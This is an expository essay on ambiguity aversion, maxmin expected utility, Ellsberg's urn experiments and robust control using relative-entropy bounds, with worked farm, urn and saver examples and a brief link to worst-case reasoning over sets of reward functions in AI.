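# Ambiguity Aversion and Robust Control as Precedents for Sizing a Set of Models

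## Sets of models, worst cases and the question of size

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. Robust control is a branch of control theory that studies decision rules that still perform acceptably when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Economists have connected the two subjects through a procedure in which the decision maker considers a set of probability models instead of a single model, rates each action by how it fares under the least favourable model in the set, and chooses the action with the highest rating. Using this procedure requires deciding how large the set is. Macroeconomists have proposed setting the size statistically, by including the models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the preferred one. Some recent methods in artificial intelligence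 (AI) apply the same worst-case reasoning to a set of reward functions, the numerical scores that define what an AI system learns to pursue, and the size of that set must also be chosen.

### Expected utility with one model

Expected utility is the standard account of choice when outcomes are uncertain. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, gives each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), and ranks actions by the probability-weighted average:

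expected utility = π₁u(c₁) + π₂u(c₂) + … + πₙu(cₙ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of state i, cᵢ is the action's outcome in that state, and u is the utility function. Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops. A hardy crop is worth 40 units of utility in any weather, while a thirsty crop is worth 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. If a wet year has probability one half, the thirsty crop has an expected utility of 50, so the farmer plants it.

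The idea goes back to games of chance, for which Christiaan Huygens proposed expected values in 1657. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) credits Bernoulli (1738) with the version that averages utilities, in which the utility function represents the decision maker's attitude to risk and the probabilities represent their beliefs. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the odds are not given. He showed that a person whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a unique personal probability distribution.

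Any dislike of risk the farmer has is already included in the numbers 0, 40 and 100, so further caution has to come from doubt about the probability of one half.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight stated that doubt in its classic form in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, people can find the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases by calculation or from past statistics, so an insurer can pool the cases and leave little to chance. Under uncertainty, no such group exists, generally because the situation is close to unique.

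Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty concerned objective probabilities. Knight thought that people facing unmeasurable uncertainty still form estimates and act on them, though later writers often take him to have meant that they hold no probabilities at all. He even wrote that in a single case the distinction makes no difference to conduct. His contemporary John Maynard Keynes went further and argued that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. The claim that unknown odds change what people choose comes mainly from Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 thought experiments involved bets on urns of unknown composition. Economists now usually call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity.

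Reasonable models can disagree widely even in ordinary cases. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered details for an imaginary couple, both 70-year-old smokers, into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The husband John's ten-year probability was 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. His wife's ranged from 11 to 27 per cent. Builders of such calculators must choose the predictors, the database and the method of estimation, and reasonable choices differ. An insurance policy priced as if John's risk were 40 per cent looks expensive if his risk is 25 per cent and cheap if it is 53 per cent.

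A follower of Savage would tell John to choose his own probability, perhaps an average of the five. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that Savage's axioms may convince John that he ought to have a probability but give him no way to pick one, and that an average needs weights that are no easier to justify. They also recall the economist David Schmeidler's example of two coins, one that long testing has shown to be fair and one that nobody knows anything about. Someone who reasons with a single probability would probably assign one half to heads for both coins, although evidence supports that number only for the first.

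This is a good argument against false precision but a weaker one for any particular alternative, since John could still assign probabilities to the calculators and average over them. The set of models adds a way to act on the spread itself.

### The worst member of a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this way of acting its standard form, with axioms to support it. The decision maker has one utility function u and a set C of probability distributions. Each action has an expected utility under every distribution in C, and its rating is the lowest of these:

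rating of an action = the minimum, over all distributions in C, of its expected utility

The decision maker then takes the action with the highest rating. Gilboa and Schmeidler connected the rule with the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald had recommended for problems where the experimenter has no prior distribution.

The farmer's choice depends on how wide C is. Suppose the farmer still regards one half as the best single guess for the probability of a wet year, but allows a range of probabilities around it.

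| Probabilities admitted for a wet year | Rating of the thirsty crop | Rating of the hardy crop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 50 | 40 | Thirsty |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 45 | 40 | Thirsty |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 35 | 40 | Hardy |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 40 | Hardy |

The farmer's choice changes when the bottom of the range passes 0.40, even though the weather, the crops and the farmer's tastes are the same in the second and third rows. The top of the range doesn't affect the choice here because the thirsty crop never does worse in a wetter climate. For a crop that thrived in drought, the top would be the worst case. The worst model therefore depends on both the action and the utility function, and is not a forecast of what will happen.

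In the first row the set has one member and the rule is ordinary expected utility. In the last row every probability is admissible, so the rule ranks each action by its worst possible outcome. A hardy crop worth one unit would then beat the thirsty crop, even if the latter were worth a million in a wet year. Gilboa and Marinacci call the worst-case account of a decision intuitive, if extreme, and it is most extreme in the last row.

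Both ends of the table have drawbacks. The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, warn that people who consider only their best guesses naively ignore adverse possibilities, while considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, found the same difficulty in estimating parameters that the data cannot pin down. The two existing approaches assumed either a single prior or complete ambiguity, and in practice both could poorly represent what a researcher knows.

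The size of the set might come from the decision maker's information, as it would if John took the span of his five calculators, or from the decision maker's temperament. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that separates the two. The decision maker learns that the true distribution lies in a set P, and shrinks P toward its centre by an amount that reflects temperament. An action's rating is a weighted average, with weight ε on its worst expected utility over P and weight 1 − ε on its expected utility at the centre. If the farmer knows nothing about rainfall, P runs from 0 to 1 and the thirsty crop is rated 50(1 − ε). The farmer gives it up once ε exceeds 0.2, the value at which P shrinks to the range 0.40 to 0.60.

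In this model, one person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when the first person's shrunken set contains the second's. A wide set can therefore reflect poor information, a cautious character or both. Gajdos and colleagues point out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theory does not describe the decision maker's information. It therefore offers no standard for judging a set too wide. A central bank that must defend its policy in public needs such a standard, because without one it could justify a set of any size by saying that it is cautious.

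The boundary of the set also needs care because every model in it might be wrong, as all five of John's calculators might be. Hansen and Sargent distinguish risk (unknown outcomes with known probabilities) from ambiguity (unknown weights on alternative models), and both from misspecification, where the models give flawed probabilities in unknown ways. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) studies decision makers who posit a set of models and fear that none of them is correct. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) represents that fear with one parameter and separates perceived ambiguity from the attitude toward it. A set limited to the models someone has written down can be too small, however much those models disagree. One remedy is to start from a baseline model and include every model close to it, whether or not anyone has named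 it. This requires a measure of closeness.

### Likelihood ratios and relative entropy

The measure that economists use most in this work starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one model gives to an observation divided by the probability that another model gives to it. For example, the baseline might be a fair coin and the alternative a bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Heads then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, in favour of the bent coin, and tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For independent tosses the ratios multiply, so seven heads and three tails give about 1.83. That result is less than twice as probable under the bent coin as under the fair one, so it is weak evidence for the bent coin.

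Relative entropy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken on the assumption that the alternative is true. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture in an online economics course, writes it for a baseline π and an alternative π̂ as

ent(π, π̂) = the sum over states i of π̂ᵢ log(π̂ᵢ/πᵢ)

For the two coins this is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020 with natural logarithms. If the bent coin is in use, each toss adds that much, on average, to the log of the likelihood ratio in its favour. A hundred tosses add about 2.0, a likelihood ratio of roughly 7.5. The quantity is zero when the models agree, and it grows faster than the gap between them. A coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time has half the bias of the bent coin but is only a quarter as far from the fair coin, at 0.005.

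This measure turns the farmer's ranges into distances. A model in which a wet year has probability 0.40 lies 0.020 from the baseline of one half, the same distance as the bent coin, and the farmer switches crops at that radius. A radius of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) includes every probability from 0 to 1. The switching point is therefore about 3 per cent of the largest radius that makes any difference, and a farmer who picked a radius by feel could easily choose one on either side of it. QuantEcon writes η for the radius and interprets a larger η as more apprehension about the baseline.

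Relative entropy differs from ordinary distance in two ways that affect which models a set contains. First, its value generally changes when the baseline and the alternative are exchanged. In one of QuantEcon's examples, an event has a probability of 0.01 under the baseline and 0.9 under the alternative, and the relative entropy is 3.82; with the roles exchanged it would be about 2.22. Second, and more seriously, if an event has a probability of zero under the baseline, any model that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away. A set with a finite radius therefore excludes all such models and cannot protect a decision maker against that event.

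None of this determines how large the radius η should be. But relative entropy is built from likelihood ratios, which statisticians use to decide which of two models produced a body of data. Macroeconomists can therefore calculate how often such a test would pick the wrong model, which they call the detection-error probability, and choose η accordingly.

### Models and objectives

In the theories above, the decision maker is unsure about models, which describe what will happen, but not about the objective, which describes what is worth having. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses many probability distributions but only one utility function. In the economist Truman Bewley's version, a decision maker may be unable to rank two actions, but Gilboa and Marinacci stress that she knows her own tastes and lacks only the probabilities.

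Some cases are near the border between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about aims. Knight observed that a producer has to predict what consumers will want as well as what the factory will turn out, and that consumers themselves do not know what they will want, "and how much, and how badly". But the producer's own aim is not in doubt, and consumers' future wants are, for the producer, a fact about the market that sales will eventually reveal. Hansen and Sargent let the utility function depend on the same unknown parameter that distinguishes the probability models, but they regard this as shorthand for later consequences of the parameter that the model leaves out.

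The worst-case rule can also be applied to a set of objectives, and the size of the set matters for the same reason as it does with a set of models. Suppose the farmer now manages the land for an absent owner and is sure that a wet year has probability one half. The owner may care about income, on which the thirsty crop scores an expected 50 and the hardy crop 40, or about the condition of the soil, on which the thirsty crop scores 30 and the hardy crop 40. If income is the only candidate objective, the farmer plants the thirsty crop. If both objectives are in the set, the thirsty crop's worst score falls to 30 and the farmer plants the hardy crop.

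The measure of closeness is harder to apply to objectives. A century of rainfall records can distinguish two models of the weather, but the owner's two possible objectives imply the same probabilities for rain, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however long the record. Evidence about the objective has to come from something the objective influences, such as the owner's instructions or past choices, and the farmer then needs a further model of how those reflect what the owner wants.

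Units cause a second difficulty. Doubling every number on the soil scale doesn't change how it ranks the crops, but the thirsty crop now scores 50 and 60 on the two objectives and the hardy crop 40 and 80, so the thirsty crop again has the better worst score. This cannot happen with a set of models, because all the models share one utility function and doubling it doubles every rating. A rule for sizing a set of models could therefore size a set of objectives only if some evidence had different probabilities under different objectives. Choosing by the worst case would still require a common scale for comparing the objectives.

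## Ellsberg's urns and decisions with a set of probabilities

### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's most famous example is an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow. The decision maker isn't told how many there are of each, so the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. An experimenter will draw one ball. The decision maker chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

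| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both of the bets they choose have known odds.

Suppose such a person had a probability for each colour. All four bets have the same two prizes, so the person would always take the bet that was more likely to win. Choosing red over black then implies P(red) > P(black). Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because the proof doesn't use the utility function.

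These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which a payoff that two actions share should not affect the choice between them. In each pair, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payoff from $0 to $100 turns the first pair into the second and changes which bet has known odds.

When Ellsberg asked decision theorists to choose, some made the typical choices and others kept to the axioms. In 1961 Howard Raiffa made what Machina and Siniscalchi call the standard argument against the typical choices. Suppose a coin toss decides between the two bets people like, red on heads and "black or yellow" on tails. They should prefer this to a coin toss between the two bets they rejected. Yet each toss gives exactly an even chance of $100 whichever ball comes out, so Raiffa concluded that "Something must give!"

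### How often people choose this way

Machina and Siniscalchi, who surveyed the experiments that followed Ellsberg's article, report that most participants were students, but that studies of business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives had the same overall result. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) varied the share of red balls between 20 and 50 per cent and found that violations of the sure-thing principle were most common at 33 per cent, the share in Ellsberg's urn.

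Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people to put prices on bets, which shows how strong the preference is as well as its direction. Each participant saw four urns of ten balls, chose a colour to bet on in each, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A random offer then decided whether they sold it or played it. The urns were as follows:

- five red and five black balls
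- red and black balls in unknown proportion
- a number of red balls from 0 to 10, drawn by lot with equal chances
- either ten red or ten black balls, with equal chances

The average prices were:

| Prize | Participants | Five and five | Unknown | Number drawn by lot | All one colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 104 | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 | 38 | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

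*Supplement to "Ellsberg Revisited"* (Halevy, 2007) lists each participant's prices. With the $2 prize, 63 of the 104 participants (61 per cent) asked more for the five-and-five urn than for the unknown one, 23 asked the same and 18 asked less. With the $20 prize, 25 of 38 (66 per cent) asked more, 5 asked the same and 8 asked less. The preference for known odds was common but far from universal, and it was no less common with the larger prize. Participants picked their own colour, so they had no reason to fear that someone had filled the unknown urn against them.

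The last two urns test another explanation, that people fail to combine two stages of chance into one probability. A bet on either urn wins with probability one half, like a bet on the five-and-five urn, but the chance comes in two stages. Halevy found that 23 of the 142 participants priced all three of these urns alike, and 22 of those 23 also gave the unknown urn the same price. Among the other 119 participants, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the five-and-five urn. Halevy concluded that the failure to combine the two stages is the underlying cause of the paradox.

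Later experiments support a weaker link. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* reports that most participants who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to combine the stages. Almost a quarter of those who did combine them were still not neutral, and all of these were among the more quantitatively skilled participants. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found a much stronger link when the first stage was subjective than when it had stated odds. Weakness at arithmetic therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the preference for known odds.

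The preference also depends on how the experimenter asks. Machina and Siniscalchi cite three studies in which it shrank substantially, though not to zero, when people valued each bet separately instead of choosing between them. It can reverse when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg suggested that many people would rather bet on one colour in an urn with ten possible colours in unknown numbers than take a known 10 per cent chance, because the true chance might be much higher. Several experiments have found similar behaviour.

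### Maxmin expected utility and its axioms

In the 1989 version of *Maxmin expected utility*, Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the usual choices by supposing that the person has too little information to form a single probability distribution and so considers a set of them. To apply their rule to the urn, let the prize be worth 100 units of utility and no prize be worth 0. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, and they differ only in how they divide the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow.

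| Probabilities admitted for black | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 only | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/4 to 5/12 | 33.3 | 25 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

In the bottom row, the person values a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" as if it held no yellow ones. No single urn fits both valuations, so the rule avoids the contradiction by using a different urn for each bet. The middle row leads to the same choices with much less pessimism.

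Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule exactly when their choices satisfy certain axioms. Unless the person is indifferent among all actions, their choices determine a unique closed set C that is convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Most of the axioms are standard. For example, preferences must be complete and transitive, and an action that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. Two axioms replace the usual independence axiom, and both concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds decides between two actions.

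**Certainty independence** requires that mixing each of two actions with the same constant prospect, one whose value does not depend on the state, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a coin toss gives the person either the original bet or a sure 30 units. With the range from 1/4 to 5/12, the value of the bet on red falls from 33.3 to 31.7 and the value of the bet on black rises from 25 to 27.5, so red still ranks higher. The sure amount adds the same value under every distribution, so it cannot change which distribution is worst.

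Full independence would require the ranking of two actions to survive mixing with any third action, and the urn example violates this. When the bets on red and black are each mixed half-and-half with a bet on yellow, their ranking reverses. Under the widest range, the red-and-yellow mixture is worth 16.7, since there may be no yellow balls. The black-and-yellow mixture is worth 33.3, because it gives an even chance of the prize on any of the 60 black or yellow balls, however they divide.

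**Uncertainty aversion** is a preference for hedging. The axiom requires that if a person is indifferent between two actions, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Under the widest range, bets on black and yellow are worth 0 each, but their mixture is worth 33.3 because each bet pays off where the other might fail.

This also answers Raiffa's objection. Under the widest range, a coin toss between the two rejected bets is worth 50, although separately they are worth 0 and 33.3. The person is indifferent between Raiffa's two coin tosses and can keep both original choices. Preferring each bet no longer implies preferring the toss between them, because that step relies on full independence. However, this reply has a weakness. Someone who can bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to pick the colour and get the equivalent of a one-third chance, so ambiguity about the urn should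 not make that person worse off.

### What the set represents

The set C summarizes the person's choices. An economist who accepted the axioms could measure it by finding the known chance of the prize that the person would accept in exchange for each bet. If the bet on black is worth as much as a known 25 per cent chance, the bottom of the range is 1/4. If the bet on "red or yellow" is worth as much as a known 58.3 per cent chance, the top is 5/12. The usual pair of choices reveals much less because, as Machina and Siniscalchi point out, any range that extends on both sides of 1/3 produces it.

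Halevy's average prices allow a rough calculation of this kind. If utility rises in proportion to money and the price of the five-and-five urn reflects a probability of 0.5, the price of the unknown urn reflects a probability of about 0.42 with the $2 prize and 0.40 with the $20 prize. The range of probabilities for either colour is then roughly 0.4 to 0.6, although the description of the urn allowed anything from 0 to 1.

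That range does not represent the average participant's beliefs about the urn. Participants also marked down the urn whose number of red balls was drawn by lot, even though they knew all the odds, and this discount was about two thirds as large as the one for the unknown urn. A set inferred from their prices would therefore include a dislike of two-stage gambles that has nothing to do with missing information.

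Optimism can have the opposite effect and make the set look smaller than the person's uncertainty. Suppose someone admits every probability of black from 0 to 2/3 but puts a weight of 2/3 on the worst case and 1/3 on the best. They would value black at 22.2 and "red or yellow" at 55.6. Someone who considered only the worst case, with a range from 2/9 to 4/9, would give the same values. An observer could not tell from choices among these bets whether the person had a narrow range or a wide one combined with some optimism.

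The axioms also don't determine what the set should be. A person who is certain that black has a probability of 1/3 satisfies them, and so does one who allows any probability from 0 to 2/3.

### Separating information from attitude

Gajdos and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem with a model in which a person shrinks a known set P towards its centre. The person ranks pairs made up of an action and a set P, so the model can describe how they value the same bet under better or worse information.

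For the three-colour urn, P is the range from 0 to 2/3, with centre 1/3. A person who gives the worst case a weight ε of 1/4 values a bet on black at ¾ × 33.3 + ¼ × 0 = 25, and so acts on the range from 1/4 to 5/12. The middle row of the urn table can therefore describe someone who knows only what Ellsberg said about the urn and is moderately cautious. Ellsberg had suggested a similar formula, with a weight for the person's confidence in a best estimate. On the same reading, the average prices in Halevy's experiment correspond to an ε of about 0.17 with the smaller prize and 0.20 with the larger.

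The model's comparison of two people by their shrunken sets rests on their choices. The first person is more averse to imprecision than the second if the first prefers to bet with precise odds whenever the second does. The comparison works even if their attitudes to risk differ. Gajdos and colleagues also show that an aversion to less precise information, in a suitably weak sense, implies Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, so an experimenter could test for it directly by changing what participants know. Experimental evidence is mixed. Machina and Siniscalchi list three studies in which people disliked a wider range of possible probabilities with the same centre, and two in which they did not.

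The model works best where someone can state P, as someone describing an urn can. Gajdos and colleagues say they offer no theory of how such information arises, and no comparable description exists for next year's inflation.

### Whether the choices are rational

Anyone who recommends worst-case reasoning to a policy maker needs to show that it is sensible, not just that it describes how people behave. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that Ellsberg's choices are not sensible. Their three arguments concern choices in sequence, the meaning of beliefs and the experiments themselves. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), sets out the test they use, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its consequences without adding new information.

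Their leading example concerns sunk costs and carries over to Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a person can pay a fee that raises the payoff on a yellow ball from $0 to $100. The person then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, chooses between red and black. Without the fee, the available plans amount to the bets "red" and "black", and the person plans to choose red. With the fee, they amount to "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and the person plans to choose black. But once the ball turns out not to be yellow, any fee is sunk and the remaining bets are the same either way. Someone who sticks to the plan is therefore choosing between red and black on the basis of an irrelevant past payment.

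The person could instead reconsider after hearing that the ball is not yellow, revising every distribution in the widest range by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Red then has a probability between 1/3 and 1 and black between 0 and 2/3, so the person takes red even after paying the fee. The person ends up with "red or yellow", worth 33.3 at the outset, instead of the planned "black or yellow", worth 66.7. A person who foresaw this would give up to 33.3 units of utility to avoid hearing a free and relevant fact before choosing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this aversion to information among the consequences that most economists would find absurd.

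The loss also depends on the size of the set. With the range from 1/4 to 5/12, the person still switches to red but loses only 8.3 units. With a single probability there is no loss. A modest set therefore reduces the losses from these anomalies but does not remove the anomalies.

One could prevent the switch by adjusting how the person revises the set, so that they always keep to the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's second argument is that the set would then no longer count as beliefs. Economists expect beliefs to change only in response to facts, whereas the revised set would depend on which bets the person held.

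Al-Najjar and Weinstein's third argument explains the experiments without changing the theory of choice. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may know more or may have arranged the odds, so caution is wise. People carry this habit into the laboratory, where it is a mistake. Halevy's results are consistent with this account, since participants discounted the unknown urn even though picking their own colour protected them. It is harder to explain why the discount persisted at higher stakes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention an experiment in which small payments made a well-known error in probability much rarer, but a tenfold increase in Halevy's prize had no such effect.

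In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg choices are rational responses to ambiguity, but he is less convinced by the problems with sequences of decisions. He replies that ambiguity, if it is real, may simply make planning difficult, and that economists may have to get used to that. He attributes the literature's failure to treating ambiguity aversion as a taste. A representation theorem redescribes behaviour, and behaviour that looks like a response to poor information might have another cause.

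Nehring starts instead from the probabilities a person finds reasonable after weighing the evidence. One action is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Otherwise the person suspends judgement, as in Bewley's theory. Revising each probability separately then causes none of the reversals described above. The person must still act when judgement is suspended, and Nehring proposes looking for a robust choice, one that avoids arbitrariness and gives due weight to every reasonable probability.

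He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a rival god does and −1 if there is no god. If there are many rival faiths and no evidence to separate them, any one of them may look attractive for its large reward, but a person has no reason to choose it over the others. Choosing one of m faiths at random is worth −11 + 20/m on average if one of their gods exists. With more than 20 faiths this is worse than −10, so the secular life is better whether or not a god exists.

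Robustness in this sense differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. A choice may be robust among one set of options and not among another, so Nehring gives up the requirement that a person who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. When a person cannot rank two actions, his tentative rule is to toss a fair coin. In the urn example, this means tossing a coin between red and black, and again between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The rule therefore supports taking ambiguity seriously, but it does not justify Ellsberg's choices.

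By requiring consistency across sets of options, however, Nehring derives a refined maxmin rule in which the set C is exactly the set of reasonable probabilities. He calls the resulting behaviour semi-rational. This result is useful for recommending a set because it gives C a meaning apart from the choices it summarises. C would lose this meaning if it were widened merely out of caution.

What makes a probability reasonable is still an open question. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the standard theory with a single probability does not answer it either. Nehring expects hunches and common sense to narrow the set well beyond what the data imply. He suggests that people decide where to stop narrowing by looking at the consequences of a wider set, which leaves more pairs of actions unranked. Tossing a coin between two unranked actions picks the better one only half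 the time. An individual can choose a set this way, but macroeconomists who build worst-case reasoning into their models have usually wanted a set that others can check, and have measured its size by relative entropy.

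## A saver who distrusts the income forecast: entropy bounds and penalties

A household that wants steady consumption has to decide each quarter how much of its income to save, based on a forecast of its future income. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) studied a saver who has such a forecast but does not fully trust it. The saver takes the forecasting model as a baseline, also considers other models that are close to it in relative entropy, and looks for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them.

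### The baseline income model

The baseline model splits income into a persistent part and a transitory part, and random shocks hit each part every quarter. Hansen and colleagues estimated it from US data on consumption and investment for 1970 to 1996. QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* lists their estimates. A shock to the persistent part builds up over several quarters and then fades by 0.2 per cent a quarter, so half of it remains after about 87 years. A shock to the transitory part soon begins to fade by about 19 per cent a quarter.

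The saver has an ideal level of consumption, and loses utility equal to the square of the shortfall from it. (In the full model past consumption also creates habits, which make a given level of consumption less satisfying.) The saver discounts each quarter by a factor β of 0.9971 and earns a gross interest rate R equal to 1/β. Without habits, someone who trusted the baseline would follow a simple rule:

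consumption = (1 − 1/R) × (savings + expected present value of income)

This is the amount the saver could spend every quarter for ever if income matched the forecast. Counting only the first 50 quarters of each shock's effect, QuantEcon calculates that under this rule consumption rises by 41 per cent of the initial size of a persistent shock and by 2 per cent of the initial size of a transitory one. Without that cut-off, the figure for the persistent shock would be about 200 per cent. About 60 per cent of a persistent shock's value comes from its effects more than 27 years ahead, which is longer than the record Hansen and colleagues used to estimate the model. The saver therefore has good reason to doubt the forecast of these distant effects.

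Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, start from a classic result that, with squared losses, the best plan depends on expected income but not on how variable income is. More variable income makes the saver worse off without changing the plan. A saver who trusts the baseline therefore saves nothing as a precaution, so any precautionary saving in the model must come from distrust.

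### The imagined opponent

To find the worst case, the saver imagines an opponent who alters the income process to do as much harm as possible. Hansen and colleagues opened their paper with a passage in which Descartes supposes that a "malignant being" is trying to deceive him. The opponent is only a way of calculating which nearby model would be worst for a given plan, so the saver doesn't have to believe that such an opponent exists.

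Under the baseline, each shock comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The opponent can move the mean to some other number v, and can choose a different v each quarter depending on everything that has happened so far. The opponent can therefore change how income moves over time as well as its average level. Moving the mean by v creates a relative entropy of v²/2, and the opponent pays a price θ for each unit, so the cost is θv²/2. (QuantEcon's lectures and Hansen and Sargent's 2004 paper charge θv² instead, so their θ is half as large for the same opponent.)

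A transitory loss of income is a poor use of the opponent's effort. The saver can draw on savings, and consumption falls by only about 2 per cent of the loss. Slow, lasting changes do much more harm because savings cannot cover them. In QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, a lecture with a simplified version of the model, the opponent's best choice of v is proportional to the current shortfall of consumption from its ideal level. Because losses are squared, another unit of shortfall hurts most when the shortfall is already large, so that is when the opponent pushes hardest. The result is a different law of motion for the shortfall:

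baseline: next shortfall = current shortfall + shock

worst case: next shortfall = ζ × current shortfall + shock, with ζ greater than 1

The worst-case model makes bad income shocks more persistent in that a shortfall is expected to grow, whereas under the baseline it is expected to stay the same size. In the lecture's example, β is 0.95 and a θ of 40 (in the units used here) gives a ζ of 1.023, so a shortfall would double in about 30 periods in the worst case. The lecture also lowers the saver's discount factor to keep the consumption plan unchanged, so only the worst-case beliefs differ.

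A smaller θ lowers the penalty on distortion and raises ζ. When θ falls to about 18, ζ reaches the gross interest rate of 1.053 and the discounted sum of squared shortfalls becomes infinite. For any smaller θ, the saver's problem has no solution. This breakdown point is a lower bound on θ, but it comes from the mathematics of the problem, not from evidence about income.

The saver keeps the old consumption rule but applies it to the income forecast from the worst-case model. Hansen and Sargent calculate the effects using numbers from the 1999 study and a simpler income process. Expected consumption stays level when the saver trusts the forecast, but distrust makes the saver spend less at first. If the baseline is correct, the gap between actual and ideal consumption is then expected to close by 0.24 per cent a quarter, or about 9 per cent in ten years. Consumption also reacts almost twice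 as strongly to income news, because the saver treats the news as more lasting.

A saver who trusts the forecast but has a discount factor of 0.9995 would follow exactly the same plan as the distrustful saver. The trusting saver is more patient, discounting the future by about 0.2 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from data on consumption and saving how much a saver distrusts the forecast, but asset prices can help because the two savers would value risky assets differently.

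The θ in this example is about ten million, but its size alone does not show that the saver is barely cautious. θ is measured in units of utility, and halving the unit in which the model measures consumption would multiply it by four. Economists therefore translate θ into the chance of detecting the opponent's distortion in real data.

### A limit on entropy and a price for entropy

There are two ways to restrain the opponent, and *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* describes a decision maker who considers all models whose relative entropies are "restricted or penalized". To see how they differ, let Vᵢ be the utility that a plan delivers in state i, including the value of everything that follows. Let πᵢ be the baseline probability of the state and qᵢ the probability under an alternative model. With constraint preferences, the opponent may choose any model within a radius η:

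constraint rating = the minimum of Σ qᵢVᵢ, over all q with Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/πᵢ) ≤ η

With multiplier preferences, the opponent may choose any model but pays for its distance from the baseline:

multiplier rating = the minimum of Σ qᵢVᵢ + θ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/πᵢ), over all q

The multiplier problem has a neat solution. At the minimum, a small change in any qᵢ must bring no gain, once a term λ ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to qᵢ gives

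Vᵢ + θ log(qᵢ/πᵢ) + θ + λ = 0

The terms θ and λ are the same in every state, so qᵢ must be proportional to πᵢ exp(−Vᵢ/θ). Dividing by the sum of these terms, Z = Σ πⱼ exp(−Vⱼ/θ), turns them into probabilities:

qᵢ = πᵢ exp(−Vᵢ/θ) / Z

The worst-case model is therefore the baseline with extra weight on states where the plan does badly, a change that Hansen and Sargent call exponential tilting. To find the rating, take logarithms, which gives log(qᵢ/πᵢ) = −Vᵢ/θ − log Z. The penalty is then −Σ qᵢVᵢ − θ log Z. Adding the expected utility Σ qᵢVᵢ cancels the first term and leaves

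multiplier rating = −θ log Z = −θ log E[exp(−V/θ)]

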